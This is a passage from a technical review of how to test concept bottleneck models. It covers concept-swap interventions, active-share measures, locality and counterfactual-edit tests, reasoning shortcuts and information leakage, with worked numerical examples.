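*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system counts as running any program if any translation between the two is allowed. Philosophers had hoped to block the argument by requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough unless the translation is also limited.

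Concept labels impose such limits. The strictest map that Sutter and colleagues tried leaves individual neurons as they are, but they still searched for the neurons that best fit each variable. A concept bottleneck model doesn't need this search, because the labels already assign a unit to each concept. The tester chooses only the threshold for "present", the rule r and the pairs of inputs, and can fix all three in advance.

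The objection partly applies again when a concept unit is a vector and the tester trains a direction inside it. It also applies when someone attaches a concept layer to a frozen network. Swapping concept units then tests the combined model, including its newly trained head, and does not show that the frozen network used those concepts when it made decisions on its own.

Even a perfect score on a vector does not show what the vector contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. In every swap, part of the model's internal state behaved like a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". When they analysed this part more closely, they could split it into separate representations of the two words. Similarly, a vector unit named "wings and tail match" could pass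 every swap while storing the two colours separately, with the head comparing them.

### When reading the weights is enough

Swaps are unnecessary if the head is linear and receives only single-number concept units. The score for species y is then

s_y = b_y + Σ w_yⱼcⱼ

and taking unit j from a source changes it by

w_yⱼ(cⱼ(source) − cⱼ(base))

Anyone who has the weights and the stored concept values can calculate the result of every interchange intervention without running the network again. In the cardinal example, a weight of zero on the bill unit would show that the output does not depend on that unit.

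Because the species compete, a unit's effect on the decision depends on how its weights differ across species. If the crest unit has a weight of 2 for "blue jay" and 3 for "cardinal", switching it on raises both scores but moves the decision towards "cardinal".

A concept's weight can have the wrong sign even when the model is accurate. For example, the heads c₁ + c₂ − 1.5 and 3c₁ − c₂ − 1.5 both give 0.5 when the two concepts are present and −1.5 when both are absent, so they have the same accuracy and error on data where the concepts always occur together. But switching on c₂ alone raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1. In the same way, a head that scores blue jays can learn a negative weight for "crest", even though blue jays have crests.

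The standard bird head has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, which are too many to read comfortably, but a short program can compare them with each species' list of attributes. If the head has hidden layers, mixes vectors or uses attention, reading the weights is not enough, because each concept unit's effect then depends on the values of the others.

### Measuring each concept's share of the effect

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of individual concepts in a model with an attention head. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) adds a concept layer and a new head to a frozen network. A concept unit can be a vector whose length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present. Its direction can represent how the concept appears in a given case.

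For each output, the head assigns an attention weight to every concept unit, adds up the weighted vectors and turns the sum into a number. A unit set to zero adds nothing to the sum but still receives some attention weight. Suppose two concepts have attention weights of ¾ and ¼. Setting the first unit to zero makes both weights ½, so the second concept's contribution doubles. The measured effect of removing a concept therefore includes changes in the contributions of the other concepts.

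In the main experiment, the model flies one simulated aircraft behind another by giving pitch and roll commands. Its four concepts are lead pursuit (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (it points behind), climb and dive. Exactly one concept from each pair is present at any time. The evaluation works as follows:

1. Choose two sets of test situations that differ in one concept, such as lead pursuit while climbing and lead pursuit while diving.
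2. For a given test situation, draw similar situations from both sets.
3. Build hybrid concept layers that take some units from the first set and the rest from the second. The climb and dive units always switch together, so that no hybrid has both concepts or neither.
4. Record how the output changes when one group of units switches from the first set to the second, and average this over every order in which the groups could switch.
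5. Add up the sizes of the effects of the units whose concepts are present, and divide by the total for all the units that count. The result is the active share.

Averaging over orders accounts for interactions between concepts. In the cardinal model with the bonus, the drop for the concept units is 6 in one order and 4 in the other, and the drop for the side channel is 3 and 5, respectively. The averages, 5 and 4, add up to the total drop of 9.

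Each hybrid is an interchange intervention with several sources, but the evaluation measures how much the output changes and does not compare the output with a simple model's prediction.

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Active share | Share if all units had equal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 95.7% and 99.3% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Aircraft | CW-Net, an earlier model | 91.2% and 98.2% | 50.0% | 50% |
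| Aircraft | iVAE, a disentangled model | 52.5% and 49.1% | 47.6% | 50% |
| Driving game | CCW-Net | 92.6% | 89.8% | 33% |
| Driving game | CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1% | 33% |
| Bird photographs | CCW-Net | 99.6% | 91.3% | 6% |
| Bird photographs | Standard bottleneck model | 97.7% | 41.6% | 6% |

The two aircraft accuracies are for the pursuit pair and the climb-and-dive pair. CW-Net predicts the concepts almost as well as CCW-Net, but its active share is no higher than it would be if every unit had the same effect. CCW-Net's training includes extra terms that reward effects through the right concepts. CCW-Net still reached 88.1% on the aircraft task without them, so most of the gap comes from the architecture.

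An experiment with incorrect labels gives the clearest evidence that high concept accuracy does not guarantee a high active share. When Rountree and colleagues added 10% noise to the concept labels of a larger CCW-Net, its active share on the aircraft task fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy for the pursuit pair fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%.

Rountree and colleagues conclude that disentanglement, which is meant to keep separate factors in separate parts of a model's representation, does not imply the right causal effects. CW-Net is better evidence for this than iVAE, because it combines accurate concepts and a disentanglement score of 0.998 with an active share of 50.0%. iVAE had a perfect score of 1.000 on a standard measure of disentanglement, but its concept accuracy is at the level of guessing. Its units therefore do not stand for the concepts they are named after, and an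 active share near 50% is unsurprising.

On the driving task, the comparison between CCW-Net and CW-Net mixes two differences. A version of CCW-Net with a single number for each concept had an average squared error of 0.0419, against 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could drive around the track. A version with 16 numbers cut the error to 0.0025, but its active share was only 75.3%.

### Does a high active share mean the right response?

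On the aircraft task, the effect of each unit comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same, so the active share does not measure what happens when a concept switches on or off. For lead pursuit, the effect is the change in the commands when the unit's vector comes from a dive instead of a climb, with lead pursuit present in both cases.

A simple model with yes-or-no concepts predicts that this change is zero. If a network followed such a model perfectly, all the effects would be zero and the active share would be 0/0. Rountree and colleagues want the vectors to carry context, so they do not regard these effects as faults. The 94.5% shows that units for absent concepts contribute little compared with units for present ones, but it does not show whether the commands respond to lead pursuit as the name implies.

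The driving game has three concepts, "left", "right" and "straight", and only one is present at a time. No comparison can hold the concept that is present fixed, so the calculation uses the effect of switching from one concept to another. The active share for driving therefore does reflect concepts turning on and off, and it is not directly comparable with the active share for the aircraft.

The same hybrids could test whether the output responds as the labels imply if the tester also recorded the direction of the change. For example, switching the climb and dive units from values that indicate a dive to values that indicate a climb should make the model pitch the nose up.

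The measure also treats any effect of an absent concept as a fault, even though absence can be good evidence. If two species differ only in that one has a crest, a missing crest is the reason to choose the other. Under the rule c₁ AND c₂, an input with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 gets the answer "no" because c₂ is absent, and switching c₂ on should change the answer. Ignoring this matters little for climb and dive, where the absence of one means the presence of the other, but most bird attributes have no such partner.

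For the same reason, Rountree and colleagues could not form the hybrid comparisons on the bird photographs. Instead, they set each concept to absent in turn and calculated its share of all the resulting changes in the output. This method cannot detect when a decision depends on a concept being absent, because setting a unit to zero changes nothing if it is already at zero.

The active share is sensitive to small positive values in the units for absent concepts. On average, only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in a photograph, so small values in the other 105 units can add up to a large effect. If all the weights in the standard model's head had the same size and the units for present concepts were at 1, an average value of 0.09 in the other units would be enough to reduce the active share to about 42%. The figure also looks less bad per concept, because each present concept has roughly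 ten times the effect of an absent one.

Training may explain part of the gap between the two bird models, although Rountree and colleagues say that the comparison isolates the effect of the architecture. Neither model used CCW-Net's extra training terms, but they gave the concept error a weight of 1.0 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the standard model. The standard model therefore faced a much smaller penalty for failing to push the units for absent concepts towards zero. Training both models with the same weight would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the weight.

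The bird labels are also a problem because they were assigned to each species, not to each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues warned that a network could therefore infer the attributes from the species, instead of the species from the attributes. Such a network would probably have a high active share too. CCW-Net's concept accuracy of 99.6% is consistent with this, although the frozen network had already trained on about 80% of the test photographs, which may have raised that accuracy.

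Finally, the shares compare concepts only with one another. This doesn't matter for CCW-Net, which has no path around its concept units, so its direct effect is zero by construction. In a model with a side channel, the shares could mislead. If the side channel accounted for nine tenths of a change in the output, an active share of 95% would be 95% of the remaining tenth. The bypass test therefore has to come first.

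A concept unit can also behave like a side channel. Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept, which should have no effect, to the aircraft model. Without the extra training terms, the placebo unit accounted for 98.2% of the measured effect, while task error and concept accuracy stayed about the same. With those terms, its share was 28.2%. These figures leave out the units whose labels changed, so they do not measure the placebo's share of the whole response. The placebo unit was a vector of 16 numbers, so it could carry much more than a yes or no, yet a check of the graph would have counted it as part of the concept layer.

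## Does each concept unit detect the concept it is named after?

The swaps in the previous section show how a concept unit's value affects the output, but they don't test whether the unit detects the concept it is named after. That depends on how the network computes the value from the input. Comparing the unit's values with the concept labels is not enough to test this, because a unit that detects something else can still match the labels.

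### How a unit can match its labels anyway

Suppose that in 95% of a dataset's bird photographs, the chest and tail are either both white or both not white. A unit named "white tail" that responds only to a white chest would then have 95% concept accuracy. If most of the white-tailed birds are gulls photographed over water, a unit that detects water may also have high accuracy. Or the unit may respond to the species itself, as Saralajew and colleagues warned.

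Several weak clues can replace a concept as well as one strong clue can. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, consider s other concepts, each present in at least a share β of images. If each one, when present, predicts the target concept with an error of at most α, they show that some predictor can use these clues alone and have an error of at most

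α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, assuming the clues occur independently. With five clues, each present in half the images and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is about 8%.

Test photographs usually contain the same correlations as the training photographs. The tester therefore needs inputs that break them.

### Editing one concept and nothing else

The most direct test changes the concept in the input:

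1. Make a copy of an input in which only one concept differs.
2. Write down how the labels should change. Giving a blue jay a yellow crown turns "yellow crown" on and "blue crown" off.
3. Run the concept predictor on both versions and subtract the values of every unit.
4. Check that the units whose labels changed moved in the right direction and that all the others stayed still.

With photographs, making the copy is the hard part. An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, solved this by generating two images together from the same random noise, one of the jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The method averages the generator's predictions for the two images wherever they are similar. It reduces this averaging as the images take shape and discards the second image at the end.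 Automatic filtering and human checks left 38,400 images of 33 species, each with one attribute replaced, covering 768 combinations of species and attribute.

Bader and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on generated images of birds with replaced attributes. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, one model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. None of the models reliably detected the replaced attributes, whether their training labels described species or individual photographs. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species. Models trained on photographs might also make errors because the images are generated, so the test needs generated images of the same birds with no replacement as a control. If a unit is right on those images and wrong on the edited ones, image style does not explain the error.

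With text, people can make the edits. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 real restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. Each aspect can be positive, negative or not mentioned. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, each labelled by five people.

These edits could expose a "food" unit that really detects a review's overall tone. Suppose the original review praises the food and decor but complains about the waiter.

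| Edit | Unit that detects food quality | Unit that detects overall tone |
|---|---|---|
| The food becomes bad | Falls | Falls |
| The waiter becomes friendly | Stays still | Rises |
| The review no longer mentions food | Moves to "not mentioned" | Still follows the remaining comments |

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to check whether explanation methods correctly predict how a classifier's star rating responds to each edit. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline that compared the original with another real review that had the desired labels. Testing concept units with these edits needs only the subtraction in step 3. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists CEBaB among the datasets with noisy, missing and subjective concept annotations, so it makes sense to start with edits on which all five annotators agreed.

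### Changing everything except the concept

The opposite test leaves the concept alone and changes the rest of the input. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features, such as pixels, that determines whether the concept is present. For "white tail", this is the tail. They measure how far concept unit j moves from its value gⱼ(x) in three ways, averaging over concepts:

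- Locality leakage is the largest possible |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)| when x′ matches x inside the local region and can be anything outside it.
- Locality intervention is the largest such difference when x′ is another image from the dataset with the same label for concept j.
- Locality masking compares the change from blacking out the concept's own region with the change from blacking out another concept's region.

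The first experiments used simple images with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent of one another. Every network reached perfect concept accuracy, but when the researchers searched for the pixels outside a shape's region that most disrupted its units, those units changed by an average of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In networks with seven layers, the average change was above 0.9. Depth affected this change more than the number of parameters did. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on disruptive images all failed to bring the change close to zero without reducing accuracy.

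This is a worst-case result, since the search can choose pixel values that no real image contains. Masking is a less extreme test. Each cell in the table gives the average change from masking the concept's own region, followed by the change from masking another region. The probabilistic model represents each concept by a distribution over vectors.

| Model | Simple shapes | Birds | Everyday objects |
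|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On the simple shapes, the standard model responds almost ideally to masking. Masking a square should switch off its "square" unit and leave the "triangle" unit at zero, an average change of 0.5. Yet the same model had the worst possible locality leakage, 1.000. A unit can therefore be easy to disrupt with strange pixels without depending on its surroundings in ordinary images.

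On the birds, masking the body part a concept refers to had almost the same effect as masking a different one. In one example, the model kept its prediction of the tail's colour when the tail was blacked out. The changes are small partly because a bird lacks most of the listed attributes, and a unit already near zero cannot fall much. Comparing the two numbers in a cell is therefore more informative than looking at their size.

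Raman and colleagues recommend the concept embedding and probabilistic models because their locality leakage on the simple shapes was lower, at 0.724 and 0.635. The masking results weigh against this recommendation, because in both models hiding a different shape changed a unit's output nearly as much as hiding the shape the unit is named after.

Locality intervention has the advantage of using only real images, and its scores improved with more varied training data. When the training set included half of the available concept combinations, the score fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on both photograph datasets. But the test cannot detect a unit that responds to the species rather than the named concept. If the labels are the same for the whole species, such a unit can output the correct label every time. Any two photographs with the same label then get the same value, so the unit gets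 a perfect score of zero.

### Tracing the circuit behind a unit

Edits show what a unit responds to, and patching can show which components carry that information. The path patching procedure described earlier applies directly if the tester treats the concept unit as the output:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a jay with a blue crown and the same jay with a yellow one.
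2. Patch one component of the concept predictor at a time and record how far the unit moves. In an image network the components might be channels, which each respond to one kind of visual pattern.
3. Work backwards from the components that matter, as in the search for bypass edges.
4. Repeat with two inputs that share the concept but differ in the background, the species or a correlated concept. Any component that moves the unit now is carrying the wrong information.

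Patching is often unnecessary for the final step into the unit, as with a linear head. If the unit's logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, the weights and stored feature values are enough to calculate each feature's effect.

Suppose a crest unit has the logit h₁ + 3h₂ − 2, where h₁ is 1 if the head has a crested outline and h₂ is 1 if the bird is red. The logit is 2 for a cardinal and −2 for a gull, so the unit classifies both correctly. Patching h₁ from the gull into the cardinal lowers the logit by 1, and patching h₂ lowers it by 3, so three quarters of the difference between the two birds' logits comes from the red feathers. The unit wrongly predicts a crest on a scarlet tanager, where the logit is 1, and no crest on a blue jay, where it is −1.

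Once the tester has a circuit for each unit, they can measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two four-component circuits that share two components have an overlap of 2/6, or one third. If the circuits for "crest" and "red feathers" overlap much more than other pairs, one unit may depend on the other's evidence. If the units for all of a species' attributes depend on the same few late components, the network may be recognising the species first.

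Overlap alone proves neither, because all visual concepts need the early layers that detect edges and colours, and one component can carry several kinds of information. The tester can use overlap to choose which pairs of concepts to separate with an edited input.

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) compared the circuits of 106 concepts in a small language model trained on Python code, by recording neuron activity instead of patching. A neuron belongs to a concept's circuit if it is active in most prompts that contain the concept, whatever else they contain. Python keywords usually appear with the constructs they introduce, so Wilam also used prompts that contain a keyword without its construct, such as the word "break" in a comment.

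For six one-line constructs, including "break" and "import", 62.5% of the most active circuit neurons in one layer responded to the construct but not to the bare keyword, though this is only 10 of 16 neurons across all six constructs. For built-in functions and types, such as "print", none did. The study did not test whether removing any of these neurons changes what the model does. Its control prompts would work well for testing concept units, because they keep the clue (here, the keyword) but remove the concept.

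### Benchmarks with known answers

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether a unit or its label is wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird photographs, whose labels have all the problems they listed for CEBaB. They instead generated pictures of robots from known body parts, which makes every concept label exact, and used a known rule to assign each robot to one of two types.

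A standard model trained on the seven concepts in the rule identified 84.5% of the robots correctly, although its "has knees" unit did no better than chance. Averaging accuracy over the units could easily hide this failure, since the average would still be 93% if the other six units were perfect and guessing were right half the time. Correcting all the concepts raised the model's accuracy to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary network, so the knees mattered to the task.

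Another experiment tested names that fit only the training examples. The robots have ten types of foot, five pointy and five flat, but the training data included only six, each with its own concept unit. In the test data, 40% of robots had one of the other four types. Every foot unit should be off for these robots, so the head cannot distinguish pointy feet from flat ones. Even with all concepts corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

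Small detection errors can also add up across concepts. In a second benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit once. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, each unit became a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent and occur at rate ε, this share is 1 − (1 − ε)^27, so an error rate of 1% affects 24% of boards and a rate of 2.5% affects about half.

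These images are much simpler than photographs, so the accuracies may not carry over. Failures are easier to trace here than in real data because the correct rule and labels are known.

### Swapped concepts that still give correct answers

Concept labels are expensive, and some models learn their concepts only from the final answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed reasoning shortcuts, in which such a model gives the right answers from the wrong concepts. This can happen even if the model combines its concepts by a correct, fixed rule.

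*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the digit-addition task, in which the model is trained with only the correct sum as a label. Suppose the training data contain just two pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5.

| Digits in the images | Correct reading | Shortcut | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 | 1 + 4 | 5 |

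With the shortcut, the model misreads every digit but still gets both sums right. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the shortcut. The first pair forces the model to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2.

Marconato and colleagues also suggest training the model to predict both the sum and the product of each original pair, and state that this leaves only the correct reading. That claim is wrong, because a model that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets every sum and product right. A third task, predicting whether the first digit is larger, would rule out the swap.

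A driving model that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two concepts and still always stop when it should. But if someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

Most concept bottleneck models also learn the head, which allows many more shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls these joint reasoning shortcuts. In its main example, the model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. Suppose the digits run only from 0 to 3, the training data contain every pair, and the model reads each digit separately. If the head is fixed to the correct rule, there are 31 ways to misread the digits and still always get the right answer. Fifteen of them preserve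 whether each digit is odd or even, and the other sixteen flip it for every digit. If the head can also learn any mapping from digit pairs to answers, there are more than 55,000 joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues report a similar gap, counting 64 shortcuts with a fixed head and about 100,000 with a learned one.

They then trained a bottleneck model on data that never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can solve this version by replacing each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives the correct 0 or 1 for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

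| Concept labels in training | True digits with correct answers, to train the head | Familiar pairs | Even digit, then odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Full concept supervision provably rules out wrong readings of the digits, but the head can still learn the wrong rule, as the third row shows.

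The guarantee also requires labels that cover enough cases. Marconato and colleagues point out that a flexible network that computes all its concepts together could fit every labelled combination and get the others wrong. In the worst case, the labels must cover every possible combination. A model that reads each digit separately avoids this because it can reuse what it learned about a digit in any pair. The attributes of a bird are harder to separate. With 112 yes-or-no concepts there are 2¹¹² possible combinations, but when all birds of a species share the same labels, the labels cover at most 200 of them.

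When labels are scarce, a developer can train several models and compare their concepts. If the models give the same correct answers but disagree about the concepts, at least some of them have learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models learned the intended concepts, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### When is context fair evidence?

Real concepts are correlated, and people use those correlations too. A birdwatcher who cannot see a gull's tail may still be confident that it is white. One could argue that it is just as reasonable for a unit to use the chest to estimate the colour of a hidden tail, and that a locality test penalises this unfairly. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bird photographs can only be labelled this way because the relevant part is hidden. But they object that such a unit no longer indicates whether the concept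 is present and becomes less reliable when the surroundings change.

The disagreement is partly about what the label means. "White tail" could mean that a white tail is visible in the photograph, in which case the unit should depend only on the tail and should not predict a white tail when the tail is hidden. It could also mean that the bird probably has a white tail, given everything in the photograph. The unit may then use context, but clear evidence from the tail itself must override that context.

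Suppose the rest of the bird makes a white tail nine times as likely as a dark one. If the tail is hidden, the unit should output 0.9. If the tail is visible and its pixels are 99 times as likely for a dark tail as for a white one, the odds of a white tail become 9 to 99 and the unit should output about 0.08. Masking the tail cannot distinguish this unit from one that ignores tails, since both output 0.9, but replacing a white tail with a dark one can, since only this unit's output would fall. The masking results on birds are therefore compatible with the broader meaning of the label, but a model that reports a blue crown when a yellow one is clearly visible fails under either meaning.

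A defender could reply that no blue jay in the training data had a yellow crown, so even an ideal estimate based on those data might not change. The label would then have a third, much weaker meaning, that birds resembling this one usually had blue crowns in the training data. That is a fact about the species, so it cannot be independent evidence that the bird is a blue jay.

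## What else can a concept unit carry besides its concept?

A concept unit can detect its concept correctly in every photograph and still pass other information to the head. Suppose a model has no side channel, and its "red plumage" unit outputs 0.95 for cardinals and 0.70 for scarlet tanagers. The head predicts "cardinal" when the value is above 0.8. Both species are red and both values round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. But the model distinguishes the two species using information other than whether the plumage is red. A user who sees the concept marked as present for both birds cannot know what that information is.

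Research on this kind of leakage dates from 2021, when Margeloiu and colleagues showed that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on features of the concept (recounted in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft values let the head use information about other concepts or about the answer itself.

### Swapping values that share a label

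The bypass test cannot detect this kind of leakage. The red-plumage model has no path around its concept units, so its direct effect is zero for every pair of photographs. The test treats the whole value of 0.95 as the concept, even if that value also encodes other information.

To expose the leakage, the tester can swap the unit's value between two inputs that have the same label:

1. Choose two photographs with the same label for one concept, and check that the unit is right on both when rounded.
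2. Run the model on both and store the unit's values.
3. Run the model on the first photograph again, but give this one unit its value from the second.
4. Compare the output with the original. The concept has not changed, so any difference comes from other information in the unit.

Suppose the model answers "cardinal" rather than "tanager" when the logit 10c − 8 is above zero, where c is the unit's value. The cardinal's value of 0.95 gives a logit of 1.5. Replacing it with the tanager's 0.70 lowers the logit to −1 and changes the answer, although both birds are red. Using a gull's 0.05 instead lowers the logit by 9, so the same-label swap has more than a quarter of the effect of removing the concept.

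A soft unit can also vary because the bird's colour is hard to see. A value of 0.70, for example, might mean that the bird is in deep shade. The tester should therefore compare swaps within a species with swaps between species. If the unit varies as much among cardinals as between cardinals and tanagers, the variation may only reflect uncertainty about colour. If cardinals cluster around 0.95 and tanagers around 0.70, the unit carries information about the species.

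Swapping one unit at a time can miss information that is spread thinly over many units. Swapping all the units at once between two photographs with identical labels for every concept avoids this problem. In a model without a bypass path, this needs no patching, because the result is the model's answer for the second photograph. If the model reliably distinguishes classes that have identical concept labels, the units must carry information beyond those labels.

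*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from PartImageNet, a set of photographs with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which name parts that many classes share. A classifier trained on the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy, while a standard bottleneck model with soft units reached 71%, with a concept accuracy of 99%. Most of the bottleneck model's classification accuracy must therefore have come from information that the labels do not contain.

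### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how informative the units are with how informative the true labels are. Write cᵢ for the label of concept i, ĉᵢ for the value of its unit, y for the correct answer, I for mutual information and H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a quantity. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a unit carries about the answer:

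CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two units carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A model's scores are the averages over all concepts and over all pairs of concepts. The subtraction matters because concepts should carry information about the answer, and many are naturally correlated. In one of the paper's examples, a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread). A "grade" unit leaks only if it carries more information about stage than the true grade does.

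Suppose there are four equally common species and two concepts:

| Species | Red? | "Red" unit | Crest? | "Crest" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | Yes | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Scarlet tanager | Yes | 0.70 | No | 0.05 |
| Blue jay | No | 0.05 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Gull | No | 0.05 | No | 0.05 |

Identifying the species takes 2 bits. The true label for "red" halves the options, so it provides 1 bit. The "red" unit has three values, which occur in a quarter, a quarter and half of the photographs, so it provides 1.5 bits. Its CTL is 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.25. The "crest" unit provides the same amount of information as its label, so its CTL is 0.

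The "red" and "crest" units are dependent even though their labels are independent, because the "red" unit also encodes whether a red bird has a crest. Half of all photographs show red birds, so the two units share half a bit of information. The "red" unit has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the "crest" unit has 1 bit, so their ICL is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41.

### Do the scores predict what corrections do?

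If the head relies on leaked information, replacing the units' values with the true concept labels removes that information, and accuracy can fall. Parisini and colleagues measured this loss as the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model under test once all its concepts are corrected. The subtraction avoids counting errors as leakage when they occur because the head is too weak for the task.

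In one experiment, two models identified every concept and every class correctly on images of simple 3D shapes. They differed only in λ, the weight on the concept error during training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. After all concepts were corrected, the first model still made no mistakes, but the second fell to about 33% accuracy. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model, while task and concept accuracy before the correction were the same for both.

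The researchers then compared many models on six versions of three synthetic datasets. The loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with CTL and 0.48 to 0.86 with ICL. They call the CTL result significant on every dataset, but the weakest correlation has a p-value of 0.059, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The models also differed in λ, which could affect leakage and corrections separately, so the correlations do not prove that leakage caused the losses.

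Like a probe, the scores measure what the units contain, not what the head uses. They can also miss a unit that carries the wrong information instead of extra information. If the "red" unit in the table detected crests, it would still provide 1 bit about the species, and its CTL would be 0. Concept accuracy would reveal this, since the unit would be wrong for half the species.

### Why models leak

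Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concept labels, units that can hold more information than the labels require, missing concepts, and a head that is too simple for the task.

The earlier lamp example shows how too simple a head causes leakage. The model should answer "yes" when exactly one of two lamps is on, which a linear head cannot compute from the true concepts. But soft units can do part of the calculation themselves:

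| Lamps on | Left unit | Right unit | Sum | Correct answer | Sum after correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Yes | 1 |
| Right | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | Yes | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No | 2 |

A head that outputs "yes" when the sum is above 1.3 is always right, and every unit rounds to the correct value for its concept. Knowing whether one lamp is on doesn't help predict the answer, but each unit's value completely determines the answer, so both units have the maximum CTL of 1. If a user replaces each unit's value with the correct 0 or 1, the model is right only when both lamps are off, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

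Missing concepts have a similar effect. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. Raising λ, the weight on the concept labels, reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, models often failed to learn the task well. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities, since an unbounded number can carry more extra information.

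### Retraining with shuffled concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a lorry might get the concepts of a rose, and then retraining the model. The shuffled labels keep their usual frequencies and correlations but contain no information about the image. A model that classifies only by the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

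Chance accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 1%. A hard model and Park's own model, which also uses hard concepts, both scored 1.0%. A model that represents the correlations between concepts with a normal distribution over their logits scored 5.0%. The label-free model, which learns its concepts from the similarity scores of an image-and-text model instead of human labels, scored 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with unshuffled ones, so its accuracy did not depend on the concepts' meanings. This agrees with the earlier finding that a head can classify well from random mixtures of a network's activations.

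The test requires retraining, so it shows what a type of model can do with meaningless concepts but not what a finished model does with real ones. Park therefore also measured how each finished model's accuracy changed when all its concept predictions were replaced with the true concepts. Accuracy fell sharply for the label-free model but rose for the other three. On CIFAR-10, correcting just 50 of the 143 concepts, in random order, lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

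A fall like this could also mean that the "true" labels are wrong, especially here, where the image-and-text model supplied them. Skirzyński and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own experiments by using each model's own concept predictions instead of the labels. If a unit already predicted that a concept was present, they set it to the standard value for "present". The predicted concepts stayed the same, so a model that used only the concepts should have given the same answers.

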